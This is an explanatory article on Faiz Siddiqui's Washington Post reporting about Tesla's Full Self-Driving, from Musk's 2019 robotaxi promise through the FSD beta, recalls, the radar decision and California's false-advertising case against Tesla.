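# Faiz Siddiqui's reporting on Elon Musk's Full Self-Driving promises

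## The 2019 promise of self-driving by software update

Faiz Siddiqui is a technology journalist who began covering Tesla for The Washington Post in 2019 and later wrote *Hubris Maximus: The Shattering of Elon Musk* (2025), a book about Tesla's chief executive. Part of his work covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance package for highways and city streets that Tesla has sold since 2016. Despite the product's name, the driver must supervise it. Musk has said repeatedly, often giving a date, that new software would soon remove the need for supervision. In one of his boldest predictions, he told investors in April 2019 that the following year Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver.

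Siddiqui joined the Post as an intern in 2015 and spent nearly four years covering local transportation, including safety problems on Metro, Washington's rail system. His editors then moved him to San Francisco to cover automation at companies such as Uber, Tesla and Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to their announcement, which Talking Biz News reprinted, he started there on March 18, five weeks before Musk's robotaxi prediction. In February 2024 he joined the Post's business investigations team to report on Musk's companies. In a memo reproduced in *Siddiqui joins Washington Post biz investigations team* (Roush, 2024), his editors credited his earlier stories with revealing "deep flaws" in Tesla's software, though this is praise from his employer. A year later he began covering the Department of Government Efficiency, the federal office that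 Musk oversaw, according to *Washington Post tech reporter Siddiqui to cover DOGE* (Roush, 2025). He was a Post reporter when his book *Hubris Maximus* came out in April 2025, according to The Pop History Dig's *Hubris Maximus*. Miami Book Fair's undated biography, *Faiz Siddiqui*, also names the Post as his employer.

### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Engineers sort automated driving into levels. At Level 2, according to Fortune, a person must sit in the driver's seat and pay full attention to the road at all times. At Level 4, the vehicle has full control and needs no human, though it may be limited in where it can drive, such as one part of a city. Level 5 removes those limits. FSD is a Level 2 system, and so is Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system meant mainly for highways. The gap between Level 2 and Level 4 is larger than the numbering suggests, because a Level 2 system can rely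 on an alert driver to correct its errors. Software that misjudges one intersection in a thousand can still be a decent assistant, but without a driver, nobody corrects the mistake.

Tesla also used different sensors from most of its rivals. In an April 2019 post reproduced by Smart Cities Dive, the company listed the equipment it considered sufficient for full self-driving: eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a radar and a computer of its own design. The list does not include lidar, which measures distances directly with laser pulses, whereas software has to work them out from camera images.

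Musk called lidar "a fool's errand". According to the live notes in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video Is Live* (2019), he argued that once software can interpret camera images well enough, lidar is expensive hardware that adds nothing. He denied any prejudice against the technology, since he had led the development of a lidar at SpaceX, his rocket company, for docking with the space station. If a car needed a sensor that sends out its own signal, he preferred radar, because its wavelengths pass through obstructions that block visible light. Tesla began leaving the radar out of new cars in 2021. His argument against lidar depends heavily on the software being able to interpret images that well. Until it can, an independent measurement of distance can catch its mistakes.

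Tesla also relied on its customers' cars to develop self-driving. In "shadow mode", the software runs silently while a person drives, so that engineers can compare what it would have done with what the driver did. Musk said at the April event that the network learns this way whether Autopilot is on or off. This gave Tesla data from hundreds of thousands of cars on ordinary trips, which are far more varied than what a small test fleet encounters. But software in shadow mode never steers, so if it would have drifted toward the next lane, the real car stays where it is and engineers do not find out whether the software would have recovered.

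### A million cars, or a million robotaxis

Musk presented the plan on April 22, 2019, at Tesla's Autonomy Investor Day. The software would first become "feature complete", able to attempt every part of a trip while a person paid attention. It would then become reliable enough, in Tesla's view, that the person could stop paying attention. Finally, Tesla would convince regulators of that reliability. According to CleanTechnica's notes, the first step was due at the end of 2019, the second around the second quarter of 2020, and the third in late 2020 in at least some jurisdictions. The first robotaxis "with no one in them" would also operate in 2020.

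Two claims about a million cars came out of the same event, and later accounts have often conflated them. The first was that by the middle of 2020, more than a million Teslas on the road would have the sensors and computer for self-driving. The second was about a working service. The Drive's *Tesla Network Promises One Million Robotaxis on the Road by 2020* quotes Musk as saying that "next year for sure" there would be "over a million robotaxis on the road".

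The hardware claim was mostly a production forecast, and not an outlandish one. *Tesla has a huge incentive to deploy self-driving tech* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that Tesla had sold about 500,000 cars with the hardware by August 2019. *3 Takeaways From Tesla's Autonomy Day Event* (Reisinger, 2019) reported that Tesla was making 7,000 cars a week at the end of 2018 and that Musk was aiming for 10,000 a week during 2019. At those rates, the total would have reached between 830,000 and 970,000 by the end of June 2020. That count includes cars from before 2019, which lacked Tesla's new computer and would have needed one. It also depends on Tesla's claim that the hardware was adequate for driving without a human, which no Tesla had yet demonstrated.

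The robotaxi claim required software that did not exist. Musk linked the claim to the hardware forecast with a sentence that became famous: "The fleet wakes up with an over-the-air update." Such an update delivers new software through a car's internet connection. The right software could turn a million equipped cars into robotaxis in a few days, but without it Tesla could meet the hardware forecast in full and have no robotaxis at all.

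Reisinger kept the claims apart, with the equipped cars due by mid-2020 and the robotaxis at some point in 2020, pending approval. Others found the claims harder to separate, partly because of how Musk talked. CleanTechnica quotes him as promising a million cars with "Full Self Driving computer, hardware, everything". The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) quotes him as promising a million cars with "full self-driving, software… everything", directly after the promise of a million robotaxis. Whether these are two remarks or two versions of the same one, a listener could easily have thought that the hardware was the whole job. A later Post article, which The Nation Thailand ran as *Tesla is putting 'self-driving' in the hands of drivers*, restates the promise as a million robotaxis "by 2020". This is the right claim, but the deadline is too early, since Musk had said during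 2020. Tesla missed both dates. "It didn't happen," the Associated Press wrote in *Would you hail a 'robotaxi'?* (2025).

Musk presented a business plan with the forecast. Owners would add their cars to a "Tesla Network" when they were not using them, Tesla would keep 25 to 30 percent of the revenue, and the company would supply its own cars where too few owners took part. Tesla projected $30,000 in gross profit per car each year, or $330,000 over an 11-year life. When asked where some of the figures came from, Musk answered, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," according to a reporter's post that The Truth About Cars reproduced. Tesla's shares fell 3.9 percent that day. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the plan "a pipe dream" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Musk plans to roll out fully self-driving Tesla next year*.

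Customers as well as investors had put money into FSD. Buyers had been able to pay $3,000 to $6,000 for it in advance, and the Los Angeles Times cited an estimate by the website Electrek that 40 percent did. If that share held across all 500,000 cars, about 200,000 people had paid.

### The Washington Post's article of July 2019

In July 2019 the Post published a long article on the plan. The subject was part of Siddiqui's new beat, but his role in the reporting is unconfirmed. There is no byline on either of two syndicated copies, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla races to deliver fully self-driving cars as soon as this year* and the Daily Herald's *Tesla's plan to deliver fully self-driving cars this year worries regulators, experts*.

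The article opens with Tesla's promise of an update, possibly that same year, that would turn hundreds of thousands of vehicles into "robo-cars". Tesla described a narrower update that would extend the cars' highway capabilities to city driving, which meant handling stop signs, traffic lights, sharp turns and stop-and-go traffic. Later in the article, the Post reports that humans would still have to stay engaged and ready to intervene "in the beginning". The product due in 2019 was therefore driver assistance for city streets, which was Musk's first step. The Post also quoted his April description of a later stage, when the system would be reliable enough that "you could go to sleep". The article's opening blurs the two stages, much as Musk had, by applying "robo-cars" to the 2019 update when the term fits the later stage.

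For the article, the Post interviewed a dozen transportation officials and executives, including current and former safety regulators, leaders of safety groups and people at competing companies. Some spoke anonymously. They expected crashes, lawsuits and confusion. They also objected that a system that needs a human ready to intervene does not meet the industry's standard for an autonomous vehicle, which is a matter of definition and hard to dispute.

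Several of the other worries were about the effects of a bad crash beyond Tesla. A former senior official of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, feared a "knee-jerk reaction" from policymakers that would also hurt more careful manufacturers. Another former federal safety official thought that if regulators didn't act, the next challenge would be a court case after somebody got hurt, and that public distrust could delay a technology capable of saving up to 40,000 lives a year. The former officials had no obvious commercial reason to want Tesla slowed down, as its competitors did, but their anonymity makes their interests harder to check.

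Critics had few regulations to invoke. NHTSA did not require companies to register self-driving cars or to use particular sensors. Fifteen companies had submitted voluntary safety assessments to the agency, but Tesla had not. The agency told the Post that it had "broad authority" over safety defects, including the power to force recalls, and would assess Tesla's vehicles once the technology was available. That power applies mostly after a product is on the road.

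California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to register with the state Department of Motor Vehicles and report their mileage and every "disengagement", when a human had to take over. Waymo reported 1.2 million miles in 2018, with one human intervention per 11,017 miles. Tesla was among the 61 companies registered to test with a human backup driver, but it reported no autonomous testing on the state's public roads that year, so there was no Tesla figure to compare with Waymo's. Tesla told the state that its customers' cars tested the technology in shadow mode instead.

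The Post's interviewees also worried about what drivers already believed. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and checked with a sensor that measured the turning force they applied. It did not use a camera to watch them. Some drivers ignored the instruction, and in June Musk had retweeted a video of one holding his hands in the air while Autopilot drove. Investigators had found that Autopilot was active in at least three fatal US crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group, had just published a survey of 2,000 drivers in which roughly half thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. Six percent thought it safe to nap, twice the share for other carmakers' systems.

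Tesla answered that the survey did not represent Tesla owners and that its own guidance was clear. The first point is fair, since the respondents drove many kinds of car and some may have known little about Teslas. The survey therefore doesn't show how owners behave, but it is better evidence of how people in general understand the name. That was the complaint of Kelly Nantel of the National Safety Council, an advocacy group, who told the Post that with a name like Autopilot, people will "naturally" assume that the car can drive on its own.

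Musk was also using the promise to sell cars. In a tweet that week he wrote that if cars with the FSD hardware became autonomous, each "should be worth $100k to $200k", at a time when a Model 3 started below $40,000. He reasoned that a car used 12 hours a week could be used for 60. Multiplying $40,000 by that fivefold increase gives $200,000, the top of his range. This calculation assumes that an hour of taxi work is worth as much as an hour of the owner's own driving, and that a million new taxis would not push fares down. It also leaves out the cost of wear, cleaning and charging. The valuation depended on the cars becoming autonomous, a condition buyers had to weigh against the dates Musk gave.

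### One crash per 2.87 million miles

As its main evidence for safety, Tesla reported that in the first three months of 2019, cars on Autopilot had one crash for every 2.87 million miles, while ordinary cars had one for every 436,000. The Post pointed out that Autopilot is meant for highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and that Tesla had declined to release more detailed data.

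An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that human drivers crash once per 3 million miles on highways and once per 300,000 miles on city streets, and that Autopilot doesn't affect safety on either. Suppose also that ordinary cars do 30 percent of their miles on highways, and cars on Autopilot do 95 percent.

| Invented example, per 3 million miles | Ordinary cars | Cars on Autopilot |
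|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 900,000 | 2,850,000 |
| City miles | 2,100,000 | 150,000 |
| Highway crashes | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| City crashes | 7.00 | 0.50 |
| All crashes | 7.30 | 1.45 |
| Miles per crash | about 411,000 | about 2,070,000 |

The cars on Autopilot go five times as far between crashes, although by assumption the system prevents none. The result depends on how much more dangerous city streets are than highways. If city streets had only four times as many crashes per mile, instead of ten, the same mix of roads would produce a ratio of about 2.7, and other factors would have to explain the rest of Tesla's 6.6. Those could include Autopilot itself, newer cars, or drivers who switch the system on only when the road looks easy.

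Tesla itself gave a much smaller figure. The Post article, as reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, also reports the company's statement that the crash rate on Autopilot was "nearly half" the rate in normal human driving, a ratio of about two. The comparison groups presumably differ, but the article does not define them. Crash counts by type of road, for the same models with Autopilot on and off, would have done much to settle the matter.

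Even a fair comparison would not have tested Musk's prediction, because a robotaxi would have no human driver to step in. Every Autopilot mile in Tesla's count had a person in the driver's seat who was responsible for doing so, so the figure describes the human and the machine together.

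## The Full Self-Driving beta on public roads, 2020 to 2023

Tesla first let customers use FSD on city streets in October 2020, ten months after Musk had expected the software to be feature complete. It sent a test version, the FSD beta, to owners it had selected as an over-the-air update. That week Musk told analysts that Tesla was starting slowly and would "hopefully" have a wide release by the end of the year, according to the Post article that The Nation Thailand ran. Tesla released the beta widely in November 2022.

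Tesla was blunter with the testers, warning them that the car could do "the wrong thing at the worst time" (Schrader, 2020, *Tesla Owner Videos Show 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Has a Long Way to Go*). Within days, owners had posted videos of cars swerving in traffic and stopping mid-turn.

The Post also compared Tesla's formal testing with Waymo's. For 2019, Waymo reported 1.45 million autonomous test miles to the California DMV. Tesla reported 12.2 miles, driven to record a "demo run" around its Palo Alto headquarters. Tesla again pointed to its customers' cars running in shadow mode. The comparison exaggerates the gap in experience because California doesn't count vehicles whose systems need constant human monitoring as autonomous test vehicles, and Tesla had told the state that Autopilot was not autonomous.

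Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a campaign to improve public understanding of driverless technology, objected to using "untrained consumers" to test unfinished software on public roads. Eshak Mir, a former Autopilot engineer, was more sympathetic. He told the Post that Tesla was trying to combine the feeds from all the cameras into one labelled video, which would give the software depth perception and replace some of lidar's functions. He also said cameras could perform poorly in harsh conditions.

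### Seven days of good driving

By September 2021 about 2,000 testers had the beta. Musk then announced a button that would let any owner who had bought or subscribed to FSD request it. Tesla would monitor the owner's driving for seven days with its insurance calculator and grant access if the driving was "good", according to Business Report's *Self-driving feature is ready for Tesla owners but regulators are not convinced* (2021), a reprint of a Post article with no byline. Musk hinted that frequent use of Autopilot would help an owner's rating. A week of careful driving is some evidence that a person is careful, but supervising software is a different skill that consists mostly of staying alert while nothing goes wrong.

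Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, objected to the expansion. The board is a federal agency that investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. Homendy called the product "misleading" and said it led to misuse. After fatal Autopilot crashes in Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, and Mountain View, California, the board had recommended that Tesla monitor drivers better and restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for. She told the Post that Tesla had not responded and was now adding features without having fixed the problem.

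Some testers had doubts too. One, whose car had crossed a double yellow line into oncoming traffic, wanted the best for Tesla but wrote that "going wide release is not the move".

### The braking fault of October 2021

A month later, Tesla sent out an update that made cars brake for no reason. The Post's account is available in IOL's *Autopilot safety in the spotlight after Tesla's update made cars go haywire*. IOL names no reporter and credits the article to Bloomberg, apparently by mistake, since Homendy speaks with "The Post" in the text. Tesla gave its own chronology in a filing with the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

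Tesla released the update to beta testers late on Saturday, October 23. The cars' computer has two chips, and one sleeps while a parked car is in certain standby modes. When a car with the new software woke up, the chips could lose contact with each other. The neural networks that interpret the video then ran less consistently and could assign other vehicles a negative velocity, presumably as if they were moving backwards. The car responded with false collision warnings and, in some cases, emergency braking. Owners reported this at highway speeds.

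Complaints reached Tesla on Sunday morning. Within hours the company cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it and returned others to earlier software. It also remotely switched off forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking on affected cars. By evening its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix. They tested the new version overnight and began releasing it on Monday morning, with the two safety features switched back on.

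Kevin Smith, a tester in Tennessee, noticed on Sunday that Tesla had turned off his car's emergency braking and collision warnings without telling him. Tesla had a good reason to disable the braking for a day, because a car that stops suddenly on a highway may be hit from behind. The lack of notice is harder to excuse, since a driver might have counted on the braking to work. "If you're testing, you need to know if they're changing your vehicle," Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post.

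On Friday, October 29, Tesla filed a recall for 11,704 cars, all but 17 of which already had the corrected software. In December, NHTSA received an amended filing that raised the total to 11,728 and cited 39 customer reports. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Under US law, a manufacturer must disclose a safety defect as well as repair it, so a recall is required even when nearly every car is already fixed. NHTSA (2021) had reminded Tesla of this in a letter on October 12, eleven days before the faulty update. While the agency was investigating crashes into parked emergency vehicles, Tesla had sent out software that helped Autopilot detect emergency lights in the dark, and had filed no recall. NHTSA wrote that a manufacturer must file one whenever an over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. The deadline is five working days after the company knew,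 or should have known, of the defect. Tesla filed its recall for the faulty update on the fifth working day after the Sunday when the complaints came in.

The filing made public the cause, the number of cars and the chronology, and Tesla had to write to the owners. The Post reported that many drivers learned what had happened to their cars only from the filing. Testers had also been under nondisclosure agreements that limited what they could share about the beta. NHTSA objected to the agreements because it relies on the public to report defects, and Musk said Tesla had dropped them. Without such disclosures, outsiders had little besides Tesla's own statements to judge how well the software worked.

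Tesla described the recall as voluntary. NHTSA had asked about the incident by Monday, the day before Tesla decided on the recall, and an agency spokeswoman declined to say whether regulators had pressed for it.

### Six videos from owners

In February 2022 the Post asked a panel of experts to review six videos of the beta, after confirming each with the owner who filmed it. The headline ended with "experts see deep flaws". In 2024 Siddiqui's editors used the phrase "deep flaws" when they praised his earlier work, which suggests he worked on the article, perhaps with co-authors.

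In one clip, the car failed to slow down enough for a pedestrian. In another, according to Notebookcheck's *Videos of Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' mode raise concerns for experts*, the car drove along tram tracks until the driver intervened. In the most troubling clip, a truck partly blocked a street and the software prompted the driver to take over, but he had to jerk the wheel repeatedly before he had control. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University who studies risk, saw "a short fight for control between the driver and the car" (Al-Sibai, 2022, *Experts Alarmed by Videos of Tesla Full Self-Driving Totally Screwing Up*).

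Tesla's safety case for the beta depended on the driver always being able to take over, so resistance to the driver's steering is worse than an ordinary driving error. In a complaint that The Columbian published in July 2022, an owner in Dallas said they tried to steer away from a car in the blind spot, believed the Tesla was resisting, and hit the median wall.

Many testers defended the programme, including some whose videos the panel had reviewed. They argued that their drives improved the software and that publishing the failures helped other developers. Their argument has some merit, since the experts could study these errors only because owners had posted them. But it does not address the objection that pedestrians and other drivers had never agreed to take part.

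Six clips cannot show how often the software failed, and owners are more likely to post dramatic drives than uneventful ones. Al-Sibai's summary, that the experts found the system was probably doing more harm than good, is stronger than this sample can support. The two accounts of the review also disagree about who gave its most pessimistic forecast, another ten years. Al-Sibai attributes it to one tester, Chris from Fenton, Michigan, while Notebookcheck attributes it to the panel.

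### Open to every buyer

In October 2022 Musk predicted that everyone in North America who had paid for FSD would have access in about a month. Teslarati's *Elon Musk confirms Tesla FSD Beta wide release to North America* noted that he was right this time, after a run of missed dates. Tesla had also loosened its screening, and owners with safety scores below 80, or with fewer than 100 miles on Autopilot, reported receiving the software.

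By February 2023, 362,758 cars had the beta or were about to get it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023).

| Date | Access | Approximate number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Early testers | 2,000 | Business Report |
| November 2021 | Early testers and owners who passed the screening | 12,000 | IOL |
| February 2022 | Early testers and owners who passed the screening | almost 60,000 | Notebookcheck |
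| February 2023 | Any buyer in North America who asked | 363,000 | NHTSA |

The wide release was almost two years late, and it was a wide release of driver assistance.

### Siddiqui's explanation for the slow progress

In March 2023 the Post published an investigation into what had gone wrong, *How Elon Musk knocked Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' off course*. Autoblog (2023) names Siddiqui as the writer. He drew on internal documents and interviews with former Tesla employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously. Musk and Tesla did not respond to his questions.

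Siddiqui's sources told him that Musk, looking for savings while supply chains were failing, decided that eight cameras were enough without radar. Some engineers were appalled. They feared that rain or bright sunlight could blind the cameras and cause crashes, and they asked a trusted former executive how to change Musk's mind. Musk overruled them, and Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was dropping radar from new cars. It later began disabling the radar in cars already on the road.

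Former employees also described a habit of quick fixes. Musk tested new software in his own car, and he and other executives then sent engineers lists of things to fix. John Bernal, a former test operator, said that after a popular YouTube video showed the software struggling on San Francisco's winding Lombard Street, engineers added invisible barriers to the software to keep cars in their lane there. Later videos looked much better, but Bernal, who drove that stretch for work, knew that the software's performance there was no longer typical of how it handled other streets. Tesla had fired him in February 2022, alleging improper use of the technology after he posted videos of FSD. He may hold a grudge, but he spoke on the record, and his example is specific enough that Tesla could have disputed it.

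The pace came partly from Musk's public statements. Bernal said Musk kept tweeting that they were almost there when "internally, we're nowhere close", and that the team then had to work even harder. If so, the predictions not only misjudged the engineering but also pushed it towards whatever could be released soon.

Siddiqui contrasted Tesla's approach with that of Waymo, which limited where its software could drive and followed strict testing protocols. His sources said that Tesla let neural networks learn largely by trial and error, while Waymo and Apple set more rules. That difference may be overstated, since Waymo's spokeswoman stressed the company's own use of machine learning.

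After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he moved dozens of Tesla engineers there, including people working on Autopilot and FSD. Updates went from every two weeks to months apart, according to former employees and documents that the Post reviewed. The documents make this one of the better-supported claims in the article. But the transfers can explain only the last few months of delay, because Musk's deadline for a wide release had passed almost two years before the purchase.

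Siddiqui reported all of this from his sources. He concluded that Musk had complicated the project through "rash decision-making, a stubborn insistence on doing things differently" and unproven confidence. The interviews support the account of a rushed team, but they cannot establish that a calmer one would have met Musk's dates. Even Waymo, which used lidar, radar and stricter testing, was still expanding city by city.

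### Radar and the braking complaints

Siddiqui's sources said that problems were noticeable almost immediately after Tesla dropped radar. As evidence, the article cites a surge in "phantom braking", when a car slows sharply for a hazard that isn't there. It takes its figures from *Tesla drivers report a surge in 'phantom braking'* (2022), an earlier Washington Post analysis of complaints to NHTSA. Owners filed 34 such complaints in 22 months and then 107 in the next three, a 23-fold increase in the monthly rate.

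Publicity is a likelier explanation than the growing number of Teslas on the road, since the fleet would have had to be 23 times its earlier average size to account for the whole increase. The surge began in November 2021, with 51 complaints that month, according to Tesla North's *Tesla 'Phantom Braking' Complaints to NHTSA Have Increased Lately* (2022). The recall over false braking had happened just before. After the Post reported the surge, owners filed about 250 complaints in two weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla 'phantom braking' issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022). That was roughly 15 times the weekly rate of the previous three months, though the cars had hardly changed in those two weeks.

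The timing is also a problem for the radar explanation. Tesla began selling cars without radar in May 2021, so these cars were already on the road for about half a year of the 22 months with few complaints. Complaints may lag behind a fault, and there were few of these cars at first, but the sharp rise in November still fits the recall better than it fits the loss of radar. NHTSA does not verify individual complaints, and many of these concerned Autopilot or cruise control rather than the FSD beta.

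The way the sensors work better supports the engineers' worry. Koopman told the Post that software needs a threshold for deciding that an object is real. If Tesla sets it too low, the car brakes for shadows, and if it sets it too high, the car misses obstacles. A different type of sensor provides a cross-check. One owner, Ben Morris, said his 2017 Model X, which had radar, rarely braked for nothing, while his 2021 Model Y, which didn't, did so every day. The cars differ in model and age, so his experience suggests but doesn't prove that the lack of radar was the cause. Tesla could have compared false braking per mile in the same model with and without radar, but it published no such figures.

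Musk had an argument besides cost for removing radar. In 2021 he told Electrek that cameras with a very high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, "but such a radar does not exist", as the site recounted in *Tesla engineers tried to convince Elon Musk not to give up radar* (2023), its reply to Siddiqui's article. His messages to the site, later published in *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025), include his claim that the existing radar added more noise than useful information. If two sensors disagree, software has to decide which to trust, and a poor sensor can make that decision worse. Electrek's Fred Lambert pointed him to high-definition radars that already existed, but Musk did not answer.

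These accounts are compatible, since Musk could have wanted to save money and also thought the radar was poor. His objection to the old radar weakens any suggestion that he removed it purely to cut costs, but it doesn't address the engineers' worry about what cameras would miss on their own. By 2023 Tesla was fitting a new high-resolution radar in cars with its latest computer, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*.

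### The recalls of 2023

Federal regulators had meanwhile tested the beta. On January 25, 2023, NHTSA asked Tesla to recall it over four kinds of behaviour. Cars could drive through an intersection on a yellow light that was about to change, stop too briefly at stop signs, adjust their speed badly where the limit changed, and go straight from a turn-only lane. According to Michigan Public (2023), the agency said the software created "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" because it did not follow traffic laws well enough. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but filed the recall in February for all 362,758 cars. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

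The October 2021 fault had a single cause, which engineers found within a day. This recall covered every version of the beta before the one with the remedy, and Tesla listed no cause. The problem lay in how the software drove. Tesla's remedy was an update to "improve" how it handled the four situations. The filing repeated that the driver must supervise constantly, almost four years after Musk had promised cars with nobody in them.

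In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the US since 2012, over Autopilot. The recall followed a two-year NHTSA investigation that began with eleven incidents involving parked emergency vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, though again it did not agree with the agency's analysis.

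Siddiqui explained the recall on PBS NewsHour the next day (Brangham and Hastings, 2023). He said Tesla had designed Autopilot for highways with on-ramps and a central divider, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. The Post had found eight fatal or serious crashes on roads Autopilot was not designed for. In one, in Florida in 2019, Jeremy Banner was killed when his car drove under a truck that had pulled out from a side road.

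When the interviewer suggested that there was no way to make drivers pay attention, Siddiqui disagreed and said the obstacle was "regulatory will". He expected Tesla to add warnings but not fully prevent drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla's filing matched that expectation. In it, the company promised more prominent alerts, suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, and additional checks when a driver used the system "outside controlled access highways". Drivers could therefore still use it there, although Homendy's board had been asking Tesla to restrict that use.

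## California's false-advertising case, 2021 to 2026

The California DMV investigated how Tesla advertised its driving software, while federal regulators examined the software's performance on the road. The department licenses carmakers and dealers, so it could suspend Tesla's right to build or sell cars in the state. In December 2025 it found that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, kept a modified version of "Full Self-Driving Capability," and sued to overturn the decision.

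### What Tesla told the DMV

The DMV had been pressing Tesla for details of its software since late 2019, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). PlainSite, a legal transparency website, released a year of the correspondence in March 2021. In November 2020, a month after the first customers received the FSD beta, Tesla gave the department a list of things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads.

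The next month Eric Williams, Tesla's associate general counsel, wrote that "neither Autopilot nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system", as Carscoops reported. Tesla added that FSD would remain a Level 2 driver-assistance feature once every customer had it.

But in an interview that December, Musk said he was "extremely confident" that Teslas would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021, according to Ars Technica. In January he told investors to expect reliability "in excess of a human this year", according to *Technopuff of Broken Promises*, a timeline by flyingpenguin, a blog hostile to Musk.

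The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. Tesla's letters described the beta and its planned release, and the company said it would test "true autonomous features" later, without giving a date. Musk could have been predicting that later product. But a company a year away from cars that could drive anywhere without a human would normally have had a date to start testing them. Musk and Tesla's lawyers also had different motives, since he was selling cars and shares and they wanted to keep the beta outside California's testing rules for autonomous vehicles.

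One record suggests that Tesla's engineers agreed with the lawyers. According to flyingpenguin, a DMV memo about a March 9, 2021 call records Tesla's director of Autopilot software as saying that "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality". The memo is the department's summary, so these may not be the director's exact words.

### The accusations

On May 17, 2021, the DMV confirmed that it was reviewing Tesla's advertising. Fortune (2021) reported that state regulation prohibits advertising a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the legal definition. In July 2022 the department filed formal accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences. In later press releases, it dated the accusations to November 2023, when it filed an amended version, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*.

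The dealer accusation, California DMV's *Accusation In re Tesla Inc. dba Tesla Motors Inc* (2022), cites Tesla's website as it appeared on five dates, the first being May 28, 2021. It objects to the two product names and two passages of text. In one passage, Tesla described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In the other, the owner gets in and tells the car where to go. If the owner doesn't name a destination, the car looks at their calendar and picks one. After the owner steps out at the entrance, the car parks itself.

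The DMV had to prove that these statements were untrue or misleading, but not that the software was unsafe or that the advertising had caused any particular crash. It argued that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were themselves claims that the cars would operate autonomously. No Tesla on sale could do so, as the company had told the department.

Tesla's website carried a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV replied that the disclaimer contradicted the original claims, was therefore itself misleading, and "does not cure the violation". A disclaimer can limit a claim, for example by adding that a waterproof watch is safe only to 30 metres, but it cannot contradict the claim by saying that the owner must keep the watch dry.

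The disclaimer was also weak because it referred to the "currently enabled features", which a buyer could take to mean that the car already had the others and Tesla only needed to switch them on. Musk had encouraged that idea in 2019, when he said an update would wake up the fleet.

### Tesla's defence

In its formal response, filed in December 2023, Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 and had never objected, so the company had relied on its "implicit approval". The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) quotes the filing. The argument has some merit, since even in March 2021 the department would not comment on whether it thought the FSD name was misleading. But all five dates in the dealer accusation fall after the DMV had publicly confirmed its review, when Tesla could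 hardly have taken silence for approval.

Tesla also invoked the First Amendment, arguing that California's rules restricted "truthful and nonmisleading" speech. That defence works only if the advertising was truthful and not misleading, which was the question the judge had to decide anyway.

Tesla's better argument was that the DMV had quoted phrases out of context and ignored the warnings around them. Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* describes the company's later lawsuit, in which Tesla argues that nobody can buy or use the features without repeatedly being told that they need constant supervision. If so, customers had at least been told what FSD could not do before they spent thousands of dollars on it. Tesla also argues that the DMV presented no evidence that Californian consumers were actually confused, and the dealer accusation describes no deceived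 buyer.

Tesla's own evidence may have hurt its case. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, Tesla hired a polling expert for the hearing, whose poll showed that roughly a third of buyers were at least partly confused about what the systems could do. The article is harshly critical of Tesla and does not give the poll's questions, so it is hard to tell how serious the confusion was. A third would still be a lot of buyers for a product whose safety depends on drivers knowing its limits.

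Tesla's other publicity weakened its claim to have warned customers consistently. ABC News' *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* reports that an NHTSA official objected to the company's X account endorsing posts that showed disengaged drivers. One repost was about a man who used FSD to travel 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack. The official thought such posts could lead drivers to see the system as a "chauffeur or robotaxi".

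In a separate suit brought by customers, Tesla argued that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud", as quoted in Transport Topics' *Tesla Says Its Self-Driving Tech May Be a 'Failure,' but Not Fraud*. The argument would also reasonably defend the words "designed to", which describe an aim, but it works less well for a product name that ended in "Capability", which suggests something the car can already do.

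### The judge's findings

Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, refused to dismiss the case in June 2024. She said the allegations, if true, raised a serious safety issue, according to The Washington Times (2024). She held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and gave the DMV a proposed decision on November 20. The department adopted her findings and announced them on December 16 in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025).

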